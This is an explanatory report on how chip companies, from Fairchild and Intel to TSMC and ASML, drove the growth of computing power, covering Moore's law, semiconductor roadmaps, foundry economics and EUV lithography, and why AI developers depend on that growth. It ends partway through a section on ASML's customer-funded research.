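# How companies have driven the growth of computing power, and what it has meant for AI

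## Computer chips, the firms that make them and why AI needs them

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Since the early 1960s, manufacturers have made chips cheaper and more powerful at a roughly exponential rate, improving them by a fairly steady percentage each year. Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on this progress because developers train and run AI systems on thousands of specialised chips working at once in large data centres. Each new generation of chips required costly research and new factories, and companies paid for much of this because they expected customers to buy the chips.

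### Transistors and process nodes

The basic part of a chip is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch. The voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others, and engineers treat the two states as 1 and 0. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which combines ones and zeros by a fixed rule, and enough gates can add, multiply and store numbers. The largest designs now contain hundreds of billions of transistors.

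Chip factories, or fabs, print these parts rather than assembling them one by one. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the process step by step. The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, a plate that works like a stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and the fab etches away the material under the gaps. Hundreds of steps build up first the transistors and then the metal wiring that joins them. Each step treats the whole wafer, so trillions of transistors form together before a machine cuts the wafer into separate chips.

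Smaller transistors made chips cheaper because a fab could fit more of them on each wafer. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds a trillion transistors. A million transistors then cost one cent. If the fab can fit two trillion on the wafer at the same processing cost, that figure halves. In practice the saving is smaller, because finer patterns need more expensive machines and a new process tends at first to lower the yield, the share of chips free of defects. Smaller transistors also switched faster, because each had less electric charge to move.

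Manufacturers introduce these improvements in generations called process nodes, each named with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 7 nm or 3 nm. These names indicate little more than the order in which technologies arrived. Wong and Plummer explain in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that the figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip and is used mainly for marketing. Labels from different companies do not match either. For example, Intel's 10 nm node is roughly equivalent to the 7 nm node of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

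### Moore's law, Rock's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore was directing research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the forecast now known as Moore's law. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the most economical number of components per chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least a decade, from about 50 components to 65,000 by 1975. By then he was at Intel, which he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) judged that one source of the gains, cleverer circuit layout, had nearly run out, and that the doubling time might lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

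Moore's law now usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. At that pace the count grows 32-fold in ten years, compared with 1,024-fold under the faster version of the law, in which it doubles every year. Both versions are observations about what the industry achieved and have no physical principle behind them. Chip architects report that progress has been slower than the two-year pace since about 2010.

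Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. Wong and Plummer put the cost of a leading-edge fab at up to $20 billion in 2023. The rule is approximate. Samsung announced a $14 billion plant in 2015, and strict doubling from there would have given $56 billion by 2023. Still, a fab this expensive pays for itself only if it sells chips in very large numbers. Its capacity also comes all at once, whereas demand tends to grow gradually, so a new fab almost guarantees a period of overcapacity. Wong and Plummer attribute the industry's booms and busts partly to this mismatch.

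A third regularity, known as Dennard scaling, concerned heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM recognised that as transistors shrink, the power they use per unit of chip area can stay constant. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores for a given voltage), times the square of the voltage, times the number of switches per second. If every length and the voltage are reduced by 30 per cent, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the squared voltage to 0.49, while the switching rate can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 ÷ 0.7, or 0.49 of what it was. Each transistor's area also falls to 0.49 of what it was (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit in the same space and run about 40 per cent faster, with no more heat to remove.

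Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and engineers could not keep lowering the voltage without making the leakage worse. Manufacturers could still add transistors, but running them all faster now made the chip hotter. Designers instead placed many processing units side by side. Much ordinary software is hard to divide among these units, but neural networks, the layered mathematical systems behind modern AI, suit them well because they consist largely of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others had designed for drawing images, already worked this way. Any chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, whether a data-centre GPU or something more specialised, is called an AI accelerator.

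### Density, price-performance and the total stock

People often use "Moore's law" for any improvement in computing, which runs together three quantities that can move at different speeds.

Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area of chip. It differs slightly from what Moore counted, because a chip can also gain transistors by growing larger. Moore estimated that the area of the largest chips had increased about 20-fold between 1959 and 1975.

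Price-performance is what a buyer gets for the money. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar. It improves with greater density, better chip designs and less precise arithmetic, and it also depends on the seller's profit margin. A more expensive chip can still be better value. Nvidia's leading accelerator cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The profit margin matters for any argument about motives, because a seller with few rivals can keep part of a technical gain as profit.

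The total stock of computing power is the combined capacity of all existing chips. It depends on the chips' price-performance and how much buyers spend on them.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose growth in density slows from 41 per cent a year (a doubling every two years) to 10 per cent. Better designs keep price-performance rising at 30 per cent a year, buyers raise their spending by 70 per cent a year, and no chips wear out.

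| Year | Transistor density | Computing power per dollar | Dollars spent | Computing power bought | Total stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 170 | 221 | 321 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.69 | 289 | 488 | 809 |

In two years, density rises by about a fifth and the stock grows eightfold. Some of the stock's growth comes from starting with no chips, but yearly purchases themselves grow 2.2-fold each year. If price-performance had stayed at its first-year level, spending would still have raised the stock to 559.

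Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that investment by the largest cloud companies is growing by 70 per cent a year and that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips has historically improved by about 30 per cent a year, though newer estimates of that improvement are higher. The same analysis finds that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Under Epoch AI's definition, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The 20 million figure covers chips sold, and because installation takes weeks or months, perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year.

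### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which went on sale in 2024, are the work of many companies. Nvidia is fabless, meaning that it designs chips and has other companies make them. Its engineers need a year or more to turn a list of requirements into a physical layout. They use design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and they design for one process node, following the manufacturer's specifications. AMD sells competing accelerators, as does Huawei in China. Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium, mainly for their own data centres. Nvidia still accounted for over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

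The finished layout goes to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other firms). Nearly all leading AI chips come from its fabs (chip factories), most of which are in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are the other companies with advanced logic fabs. Intel built its business as an integrated manufacturer, designing and making its own chips.

TSMC depends on suppliers in turn. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that these firms complement one another more than they compete, since a production line cannot run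 if it lacks any essential type of machine. The same is true of materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of wafers, and a shortage of even a cheap chemical can halt a fab if no other supplier meets the purity standard.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, which is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging technique it calls CoWoS. ASE and Amkor also package and test chips on a large scale. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai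 (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron build the packaged chips into servers.

Most of the servers go to hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They use some of it themselves and rent out much of the rest, including to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

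Chip output grows only as fast as the slowest stage of production allows, and the companies at each stage face different incentives. Nvidia can order more chips without owning a chip factory, but the foundry or memory maker that would have to build the extra capacity bears the risk of a glut if demand fades.

### Why AI developers want more computing power

An AI model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, computers repeatedly run examples through the network, measure its errors and adjust the values slightly to reduce those errors. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. A chip's performance is measured in calculations per second, so training compute equals number of chips × peak calculations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × training time in seconds. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup>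 calculations per second, running at 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days, deliver about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A developer who wants ten times as much can buy better chips, buy more of them, use them more efficiently or train for longer.

AI developers want more computing power because larger training runs, with more data, have consistently produced more capable models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to 1.4 times a year, so better transistors alone could not have produced this growth.

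Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes far less computation than training the model did, but the total grows with the number of users and requests. It also grows with the length of the work, and recent models often reason at length before they reply or carry out tasks with many steps. Customers pay for inference, while training is an investment in future products. The same accelerators can often do either job, so a developer short of chips has to choose between serving current customers and building its next model. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

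AI developers are now among the customers whose money pays for better chips, as others were before them. American defence orders supported the industry in its early years, but Wong and Plummer put military demand today at less than 2 per cent of the market. This leaves open who sustained sixty years of growth and whether commercial motives set its pace. The companies might simply have profited from gains that engineering would have delivered at much the same speed under any owner. If commercial motives mattered, the rate of improvement should have shifted when competition, demand or the cost of a new fab changed.

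## Historical records: how Fairchild and Intel turned a forecast into a schedule

Moore based his 1965 forecast on an argument about manufacturing cost. Over the next thirty years, Fairchild, Intel and eventually most of the chip industry came to use the forecast as a timetable. The papers, speeches and interviews that record this change are good evidence of what the companies wanted from Moore's law, but much weaker evidence that it sped up improvements in chips.

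### Why the cheapest chip kept getting bigger

In 1965, many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled trying to convince them that integrated circuits had a future.

*Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* argues that adding a few components (transistors, resistors and so on) to a simple chip lowers the cost per component, because the silicon and package cost almost the same as before. But each extra component adds another chance of a defect, and a single defect can ruin the chip. Beyond a certain number of components, the manufacturer loses more on scrapped chips than it saves by spreading the cost of the silicon and package. A graph of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped.

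A simplified model shows what moves the bottom. Suppose a chip costs *C* to make and package and holds *n* components, each with a small independent chance *p* of a fault that ruins the chip. The share of chips that work is then about e<sup>−pn</sup>, and

cost per working component ≈ *C* ÷ (*n* × e<sup>−pn</sup>).

This is lowest when *n* = 1/*p*. For a chip that costs $10, the figures are:

| Components per chip | Cost of each, 2% fault rate | Cost of each, 1% fault rate |
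|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.22 | $1.11 |
| 25 | $0.66 | $0.51 |
| 50 | **$0.54** | $0.33 |
| 100 | $0.74 | **$0.27** |
| 200 | $2.73 | $0.37 |

Halving the fault rate raises the number of components per chip at which each component costs least from 50 to 100, and halves that cost. In practice, manufacturers also shrank the components, so they could fit more on a chip without exposing a larger area of silicon to defects.

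Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about ten components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected this number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and he extended the same line to get 65,000 for 1975. He had very little data, only a single transistor from 1959 and a few Fairchild circuits. He also assumed that the most complex chips on sale would never be much larger than the cheapest size, because costs rose so steeply beyond it.

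Moore's 1965 article treats the pace of improvement largely as a question of what manufacturers would find worth paying for. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch with the precision fabs had already achieved. He saw no fundamental obstacle to perfect yields, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed". Manufacturers were not making that effort because packaging cost far more than the silicon inside it, so better yields would have saved them little. He also warned that the maker of such a complex chip would have to spread the design cost over many identical copies or automate the design.

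The forecast held up well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the following decade, where Moore had predicted ten.

### The 1975 revision and the memories Intel never sold

Moore returned to the subject in 1975 and identified three causes of the growth. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, which mostly meant using the empty space between components.

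The most complex chip on Moore's graph was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which stores data as small packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. Its storage area needed no separate contacts, so its components already sat almost as close together as they could. Moore thought better layouts might increase the number of components per chip by another factor of four at most. After that, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. Those two had produced a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, a doubling about every 21 months, close to the two years Moore now forecast.

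He still expected the yearly doublings to last until about 1980, but he was wrong. In his 1995 talk he attributed the mistake to knowing too much about Intel's plans. Intel was about to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity of the one on his graph and was working on another four times larger again, so he thought he knew where the next few points would fall. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging material were erasing stored bits in memory chips, and CCDs were especially sensitive to this. Intel never brought the larger CCDs to market, and growth slowed immediately.

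So the 1975 forecast partly described what one company intended to sell, which is a reason to be careful about treating Moore as an outside observer of the industry. Moore forecast faster growth and the company intended to deliver it, but a physical problem prevented it.

### What Fairchild and Intel wanted from the law

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) examined this history using Moore's papers, the speeches of Intel's Andrew Grove, and interviews with people in the American and Japanese industries. He concludes that Moore designed Moore's law to drive innovation in products and manufacturing, to sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and to help the two companies outcompete other chip makers.

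One forecast could influence engineers, customers and rivals at once. Engineers who know the expected density of the next generation have a target to design for. Customers who expect prices to keep falling can plan equipment around chips that are still too expensive or that nobody makes yet. Rivals have to match the pace or explain to those customers why they cannot. Moore made the case to colleagues before he made it to the public. The Computer History Museum's *1965* lists an internal Fairchild paper he wrote in 1964, *The Future of Integrated Electronics*.

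Intel could not keep to the schedule alone, because it bought its materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies. According to Lécuyer, this was why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily across the industry. In a 1995 talk to specialists in lithography, the printing of chip patterns, for example, Moore was both making a forecast and, as Intel's chairman, telling suppliers what a large customer would need next. He said that a typical production machine had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He did not see how conventional optics could print lines finer than 180 nanometres, and he told his audience that they would have to come up with something new. He also asked them to keep it affordable, since he increasingly believed that finance would control the rate of progress.

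Moore's own recollections are more modest than Lécuyer's conclusion. In 1995 he said he had not expected his original estimate to be very precise, and in a 2005 interview he doubted that anyone had planned a business around the 1975 version. Memories from decades later deserve less weight than documents written at the time, but "designed" may still be too strong a word for 1965. The evidence fits at least as well with a sales argument that proved useful and that Moore and Intel later used more deliberately. Company papers are also limited as evidence, because a manager's speech about keeping up with Moore's law does not prove that engineers set their deadlines by it.

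### Japanese competition made delay expensive

Until the late 1970s, American companies dominated the industry, and only a few could make each new type of memory chip. If they were all late with a new generation, none of them lost much business to the others.

From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics firms, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba, ran a joint research programme on chip manufacturing. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that most observers thought such projects had greatly improved Japanese firms' technology. The firms concentrated on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's working memory. One company's DRAM could replace another's, so buyers chose mainly on price and quality, which gave companies with better manufacturing processes a clear advantage.

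The contest reached its critical point with the 64K DRAM, which stored about 64,000 bits. Most American companies tried to introduce techniques they would need for the next generation and ran into unexpected problems. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market well before most of their American rivals. By the time the latecomers had chips to sell, the leaders had expanded production and cut their costs and prices. By the early 1980s Japanese firms held most of the DRAM market.

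A company could therefore lose by being slow or by attempting too much at once. This is fairly strong evidence that rivalry kept chips on schedule, since American manufacturers left to themselves would probably have delivered the 64K generation late. It is weaker evidence that rivalry made progress faster than the earlier trend. Japanese government funding also complicates the case, because the new competitors did not arrive through private investment alone.

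### How the roadmaps worked

American companies responded to the Japanese challenge partly by cooperating, including through SEMATECH, a research consortium that the government helped to fund. Their cooperation led to a series of technology roadmaps. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes a roadmap as the product of joint planning in which an industry agrees on performance targets, the technologies that might meet them and a common path for research.

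Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, give an insiders' account of the first roadmaps. Spencer ran SEMATECH and Seidel led one of the working groups. Moore chaired the technology committee of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, and in November 1992 he chaired a three-day workshop in Texas to plan the next fifteen years. About 200 people from companies, universities and government took part, divided into eleven groups for subjects such as lithography, wiring and packaging. Each group worked out what its technology would have to achieve in each generation, and the groups then compared and revised their plans until they were compatible. Almost 300 people attended the next workshop, which produced the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) of 1994.

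The 1994 roadmap's main targets for DRAM were these:

| Year of first shipment | Smallest feature (nm) | Bits per chip | Cost per million bits (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 350 | 64 million | 17 |
| 1998 | 250 | 256 million | 7 |
| 2001 | 180 | 1 billion | 3 |
| 2004 | 130 | 4 billion | 1 |
| 2007 | 100 | 16 billion | 0.5 |
| 2010 | 70 | 64 billion | 0.2 |

These headline figures came with requirements for defect rates, wafer sizes, operating voltages and the number of wiring layers. The 1992 plan had also divided the cost of processing a wafer, allowing 35 per cent for lithography and 25 per cent for wiring and etching. A supplier could see what its machine had to do, when chip makers would need it and roughly how much they could afford to spend.

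The shared dates mattered because a new generation of chips needs many inventions to be ready at the same time. Suppose one company must develop a lithography machine and another the light-sensitive coating it needs. Each has to spend $100 million several years in advance. Each will earn $150 million if the other's product is ready and nothing if it isn't. Investing makes sense only if a company thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to deliver on time. If both doubt that, both wait, even though both would profit if they went ahead. A date that the two companies helped set can make each more confident in the other without a contract, and they remain free to compete with other suppliers for orders.

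The working groups also looked for what Flamm calls "showstoppers", missing technologies that could delay an entire generation of chips, so that companies could direct more research towards them. Competitors that jointly plan the pace of new technology might normally attract antitrust scrutiny, but an American law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited protection.

The roadmap became international after the 1997 edition. Trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sponsored the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), and Flamm knew of no other high-technology industry whose major producers all coordinated in such detail. In 2016 the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), run by the engineering association IEEE, succeeded it. Paolo Gargini led the ITRS and then chaired the IRDS. The Chip Letter's *Moore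 on Moore* describes his proposal to replace the nanometre names of process nodes with the spacing of transistor gates, the spacing of wires and the number of layers of devices.

Lécuyer argues that Moore and his associates established the roadmaps to set the direction and speed of innovation for the whole industry. He says Intel's skilful handling of them made the company more competitive and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Intel had to share control of the roadmaps. An engineer from Motorola, a rival chip maker, chaired the group that coordinated the 1994 edition, and other companies supplied many of the people who wrote the targets. But a roadmap that brought better equipment to everyone on time was especially valuable to Intel, because it was well placed to use that equipment first.

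### Was Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy?

The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that it came true because companies believed it and acted on it. The planning documents support this idea. Spencer and Seidel report that the 1994 roadmap assumed complexity would increase fourfold every three years for another fifteen years. Many experts doubted the industry could manage this, but the planners could not agree on a slower rate, so they kept the assumption and worked out what it would require. The plan therefore started from Moore's law rather than from the engineers' own estimates of what was feasible.

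Flamm describes a similar habit before there were any roadmaps. Companies planned around Moore's law because they expected their competitors to follow it, even though the schedule did not necessarily maximise their profits. A company that slows down alone may lose a great deal, and it gains no competitive advantage if everyone else slows down too. People in the industry repeatedly called for longer gaps between process nodes to improve profitability, but as of 2009 companies had mostly ignored these calls.

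The published schedules were often wrong, which counts against the theory that they were self-fulfilling prophecies. Moore's 1975 paper predicted about five more years of yearly doubling, but growth slowed immediately. The 1994 roadmap kept the traditional three-year gap between nodes, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year early. The 1997 edition then adopted a two-year gap. Later editions repeatedly predicted a return to three years, while companies kept introducing nodes every two. If companies had simply been following the published schedules, they would not have run both ahead of them and behind them. They seem to have acted on what they expected their rivals to do, and the roadmap was one of several sources of that expectation.

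Flamm also tried to estimate how much the change from three-year to two-year nodes lowered prices. The price of a given level of microprocessor performance fell by about 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. He attributes roughly half of the decline in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the faster arrival of new nodes, or about 8 to 17 per cent of the total decline. Flamm notes that this estimate leaves out other benefits of smaller transistors, such as higher speed.

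Even this modest share is not all due to the roadmap, because global competition was intensifying at the same time. In Flamm's data, the prices of power transistors and thyristors (electronic switches for large currents) went from almost flat in the early 1990s to falling by 10 to 13 per cent a year, even though these parts depend far less on the newest nodes. Something besides faster nodes, perhaps thinner profit margins, was therefore pushing down chip prices in general. Flamm was not neutral either, since as an official he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

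Another explanation for the law's success is that it looked accurate partly because people kept revising it. Moore's original version described the cheapest size of chip, while his 1975 version described the most complex chips and slowed the pace. The 1994 roadmap's fourfold increase every three years amounts to a doubling every 18 months, which is also the popular version of the law, though Moore never gave that figure. The Chip Letter quotes him attributing it to Dave House of Intel, who was estimating computer performance and allowed for faster transistors as well as more of them.

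Doubling every 18 months rather than every two years gives about ten times as much growth over twenty years. Moore joked in 1995 that people now applied his name to almost anything in the industry that formed a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The choice of chips also helped produce a straight line. His 1975 graph had no points between 1965 and 1968, and he later explained that it had been hard to find products from those years that came close to the potential limit.

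The revisions weaken one argument for the prophecy theory, that such an accurate prediction must have been guiding events. Companies may still have planned around the law, since a firm can take a two-year doubling seriously even if everyone was talking about a one-year doubling a decade earlier. The growth itself was exponential by any of these definitions.

Archives are most useful for showing motive. They can establish that Moore wanted to sell integrated circuits, that Intel needed its suppliers to keep up and that companies feared falling behind. Every major manufacturer knew about Moore's law, so there is no comparable industry to show how chips would have developed without it. Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, treats the roadmap as one important part of a broader arrangement that grew out of technological, economic and institutional changes,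 which makes the roadmap's effect hard to isolate.

Some evidence hints at what would have happened without Moore's law. In 1964, a year before Moore's article, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse told a conference that manufacturers would fit 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer by 1974. Moore was in the audience and thought the prediction ridiculous. Since Knowles foresaw very rapid growth before Moore's law existed, the law was probably not what made such growth possible. More plausibly, it helped separate companies have their parts of each new generation ready at the same time. Even that had limits, because the slowdown since about 2010 began while the industry was still publishing roadmaps.

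## Company case studies: how the lead passed from Intel to TSMC and ASML

In 2014 Intel had the most advanced chip factories in the world and used them almost entirely for its own processors. Within five years the foundry TSMC had overtaken it, and the next generation of chips needed machines that only ASML could supply. Intel had helped write the industry's roadmaps but still failed to keep to their schedule. The three companies differed in who their customers were and in who paid when a factory stood idle.

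### TSMC and the cost of an empty fab

Before 1987, a company with a new chip design had to build its own factory or find a chip maker willing to sell it spare capacity. That chip maker often sold competing products, yet it would see the design long before launch and could make its own chips first in a shortage. In 1987, Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded TSMC to make chips only for other companies. TSMC has no products of its own to favour, and it earns more when its customers' chips sell well.

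Governments contributed to this shift alongside private investors. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) reports that Taiwan's government provided $100 million to help TSMC build its foundry. It also reports that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan supported chip prices, which helped newcomers in Taiwan and South Korea enter the market at a profit. Stronger international protection of patents and trade secrets from 1995 made chip designers less afraid that their work would leak to a foundry's other customers. By 2020, four of the ten largest chip companies by revenue were fabless: Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple.

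Apple's choice of manufacturer suggests that TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers was valuable. Samsung made the processors for the first iPhones while selling phones of its own, and in 2011 Apple sued it for copying the iPhone. Between 2014 and 2016 Apple moved production of its processors to TSMC. TSMC's technology was also very good by then, so it is unclear how much the rivalry with Samsung contributed to the move.

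TSMC took a long time to catch up. Paolo Gargini, the former Intel engineer who led the international semiconductor roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that TSMC began with older, less profitable processes and came "within shooting range of the leading companies" by about 2000. To match them, it had to win enough orders to fill the most expensive fabs in the industry.

A fab that costs $20 billion, can process 600,000 wafers a year and stays competitive for five years would process 3 million wafers if it were always full. The owner would have to recover about $6,700 per wafer to cover the building and machines. At half use, that figure doubles because the same $20 billion is spread over half as many wafers. The last column is based on 500 working phone processors per wafer.

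| Wafers a year | Share of capacity used | Capital cost per wafer | Capital cost per phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 100% | $6,700 | $13 |
| 450,000 | 75% | $8,900 | $18 |
| 300,000 | 50% | $13,300 | $27 |
| 200,000 | 33% | $20,000 | $40 |

If three companies each need 200,000 wafers a year and each builds its own fab, their capital cost is $20,000 per wafer. If all three use one foundry, the cost falls to $6,700, so the foundry has plenty of room to add a profit and still be cheaper. The cost per wafer of developing a new process also falls with volume, because a company pays for development once, however many wafers it sells.

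Pooling also steadies orders. If ten customers of equal size place orders that each vary independently by 30 per cent around their average, the total varies by only about 9.5 per cent (30 ÷ √10). Real orders tend to rise and fall together in the industry's booms and busts, so the actual benefit is smaller.

### How phones paid for new nodes

A company that sells 200 million phones a year would need 400,000 of the wafers in this example, or two-thirds of the fab's capacity. Apple sold roughly 200 million iPhones a year in the late 2010s. It released new models every autumn and was willing to pay for a better process because buyers notice speed and battery life. Its processors were among the first products made on TSMC's 7 nm node in 2018, and chips for smartphones of all brands brought in about half of TSMC's revenue at the end of the decade.

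Phone processors also suit a young process because they are small. Early on, a fab might leave one defect in every two square centimetres of silicon. By the same rule that governed Moore's cost curve, about 61 per cent of chips measuring one square centimetre would then work, but only 2 per cent of chips measuring eight. Once the fab has cut defects to a fifth, the shares rise to 90 and 45 per cent. Nvidia's A100, an AI accelerator of about eight square centimetres, went on sale in 2020 on a version of the 7 nm process that phone makers had started paying for in 2018. Phone buyers therefore covered much of the cost of learning to make a process good enough for large AI chips. Another group of customers might have done so instead, but it is hard to name one that placed orders on the same scale in the 2010s.

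### Why most companies left the leading edge

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made leading-edge logic chips. Each new node made it more expensive to stay at the leading edge, and companies without enough volume dropped out. AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors, spun off its fabs in 2009 as the foundry GlobalFoundries. In 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its fabs.

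GlobalFoundries was the next to give up. It had planned to begin early production at 7 nm in spring 2018, but in August it stopped developing the process. Gargini estimated that a company needed perhaps $30 billion of revenue a year to keep up, and GlobalFoundries had about $6 billion. TSMC was already making many of the most advanced chips for AMD, GlobalFoundries' former parent, so GlobalFoundries could not rely on AMD's orders to fill a new fab.

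Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Communications of the ACM that, by some accounts, the cost per transistor had stopped falling somewhere around the 22 or 14 nm node. Many chip designers saw no reason to move to a newer node unless, like makers of phone chips, they needed the best performance available. Demand for newer nodes was still large, but it came from fewer buyers and could support fewer fabs.

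That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Bown and Wang cite an industry estimate that TSMC made 92 per cent of the world's chips below 10 nm and Samsung the other 8. The cut-off exaggerates the concentration because it excludes Intel's 10 nm process, which was comparable to its rivals' sub-10 nm processes. The estimate is accurate for foundries, though. A fabless company that wanted the newest process could choose only TSMC or Samsung, and most chose TSMC.

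### ASML and the long wait for EUV

All three survivors faced the same obstacle. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

*k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* is a number that engineers can push down to about 0.28 in practice. From the early 2000s the best machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With water between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture reached 1.35, which gives lines about 40 nanometres wide, or one line every 80 nanometres once the gaps are included.

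Chip makers placed lines even closer together through multiple patterning, forming one set of lines and then more in the spaces between them. Two rounds can reduce the spacing to about 40 nanometres. Each round adds processing steps, cost and chances of a defect or misalignment.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's first production machines had a numerical aperture of 0.33, for which the formula gives lines about 11 nanometres wide. In practice the lines were about 13 nanometres wide. Japanese researchers had printed patterns with EUV light in the 1980s, and Intel led an American research consortium on it from 1997, but volume production began only around 2018.

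One reason for the delay is that almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, which leaves about 2 per cent after eleven reflections (0.7<sup>11</sup>), so the source must be very bright. In ASML's design, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The tin can also dirty the mirror that collects the light. A machine with a dim source can still print, but each wafer takes longer, and a machine that costs more than €100 million has to process a great many wafers to be worth buying.

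In October 2012, ASML reported that the light source still limited the productivity of its EUV systems, and announced an agreement to merge with Cymer, the American company that made the source (ASML, 2012).

### Why customers funded their supplier

In July 2012, ASML announced a programme in which its customers would buy its shares and pay for part of its research (ASML, 2012). Intel joined at once and TSMC followed in August. When Samsung agreed later that month, ASML declared the programme complete (ASML, 2012). The table's figure for Intel's share purchase is the 62,977,877 shares that ASML issued for Intel multiplied by the agreed price of €39.91 (ASML, 2012).

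| Company | Research funding (€ million) | Stake in ASML | Payment for shares (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 829 | 15% | 2,513 |
| TSMC | 276 | 5% | 838 |
| Samsung | 276 | 3% | 503 |
| Total | 1,381 | 23% | 3,854 |

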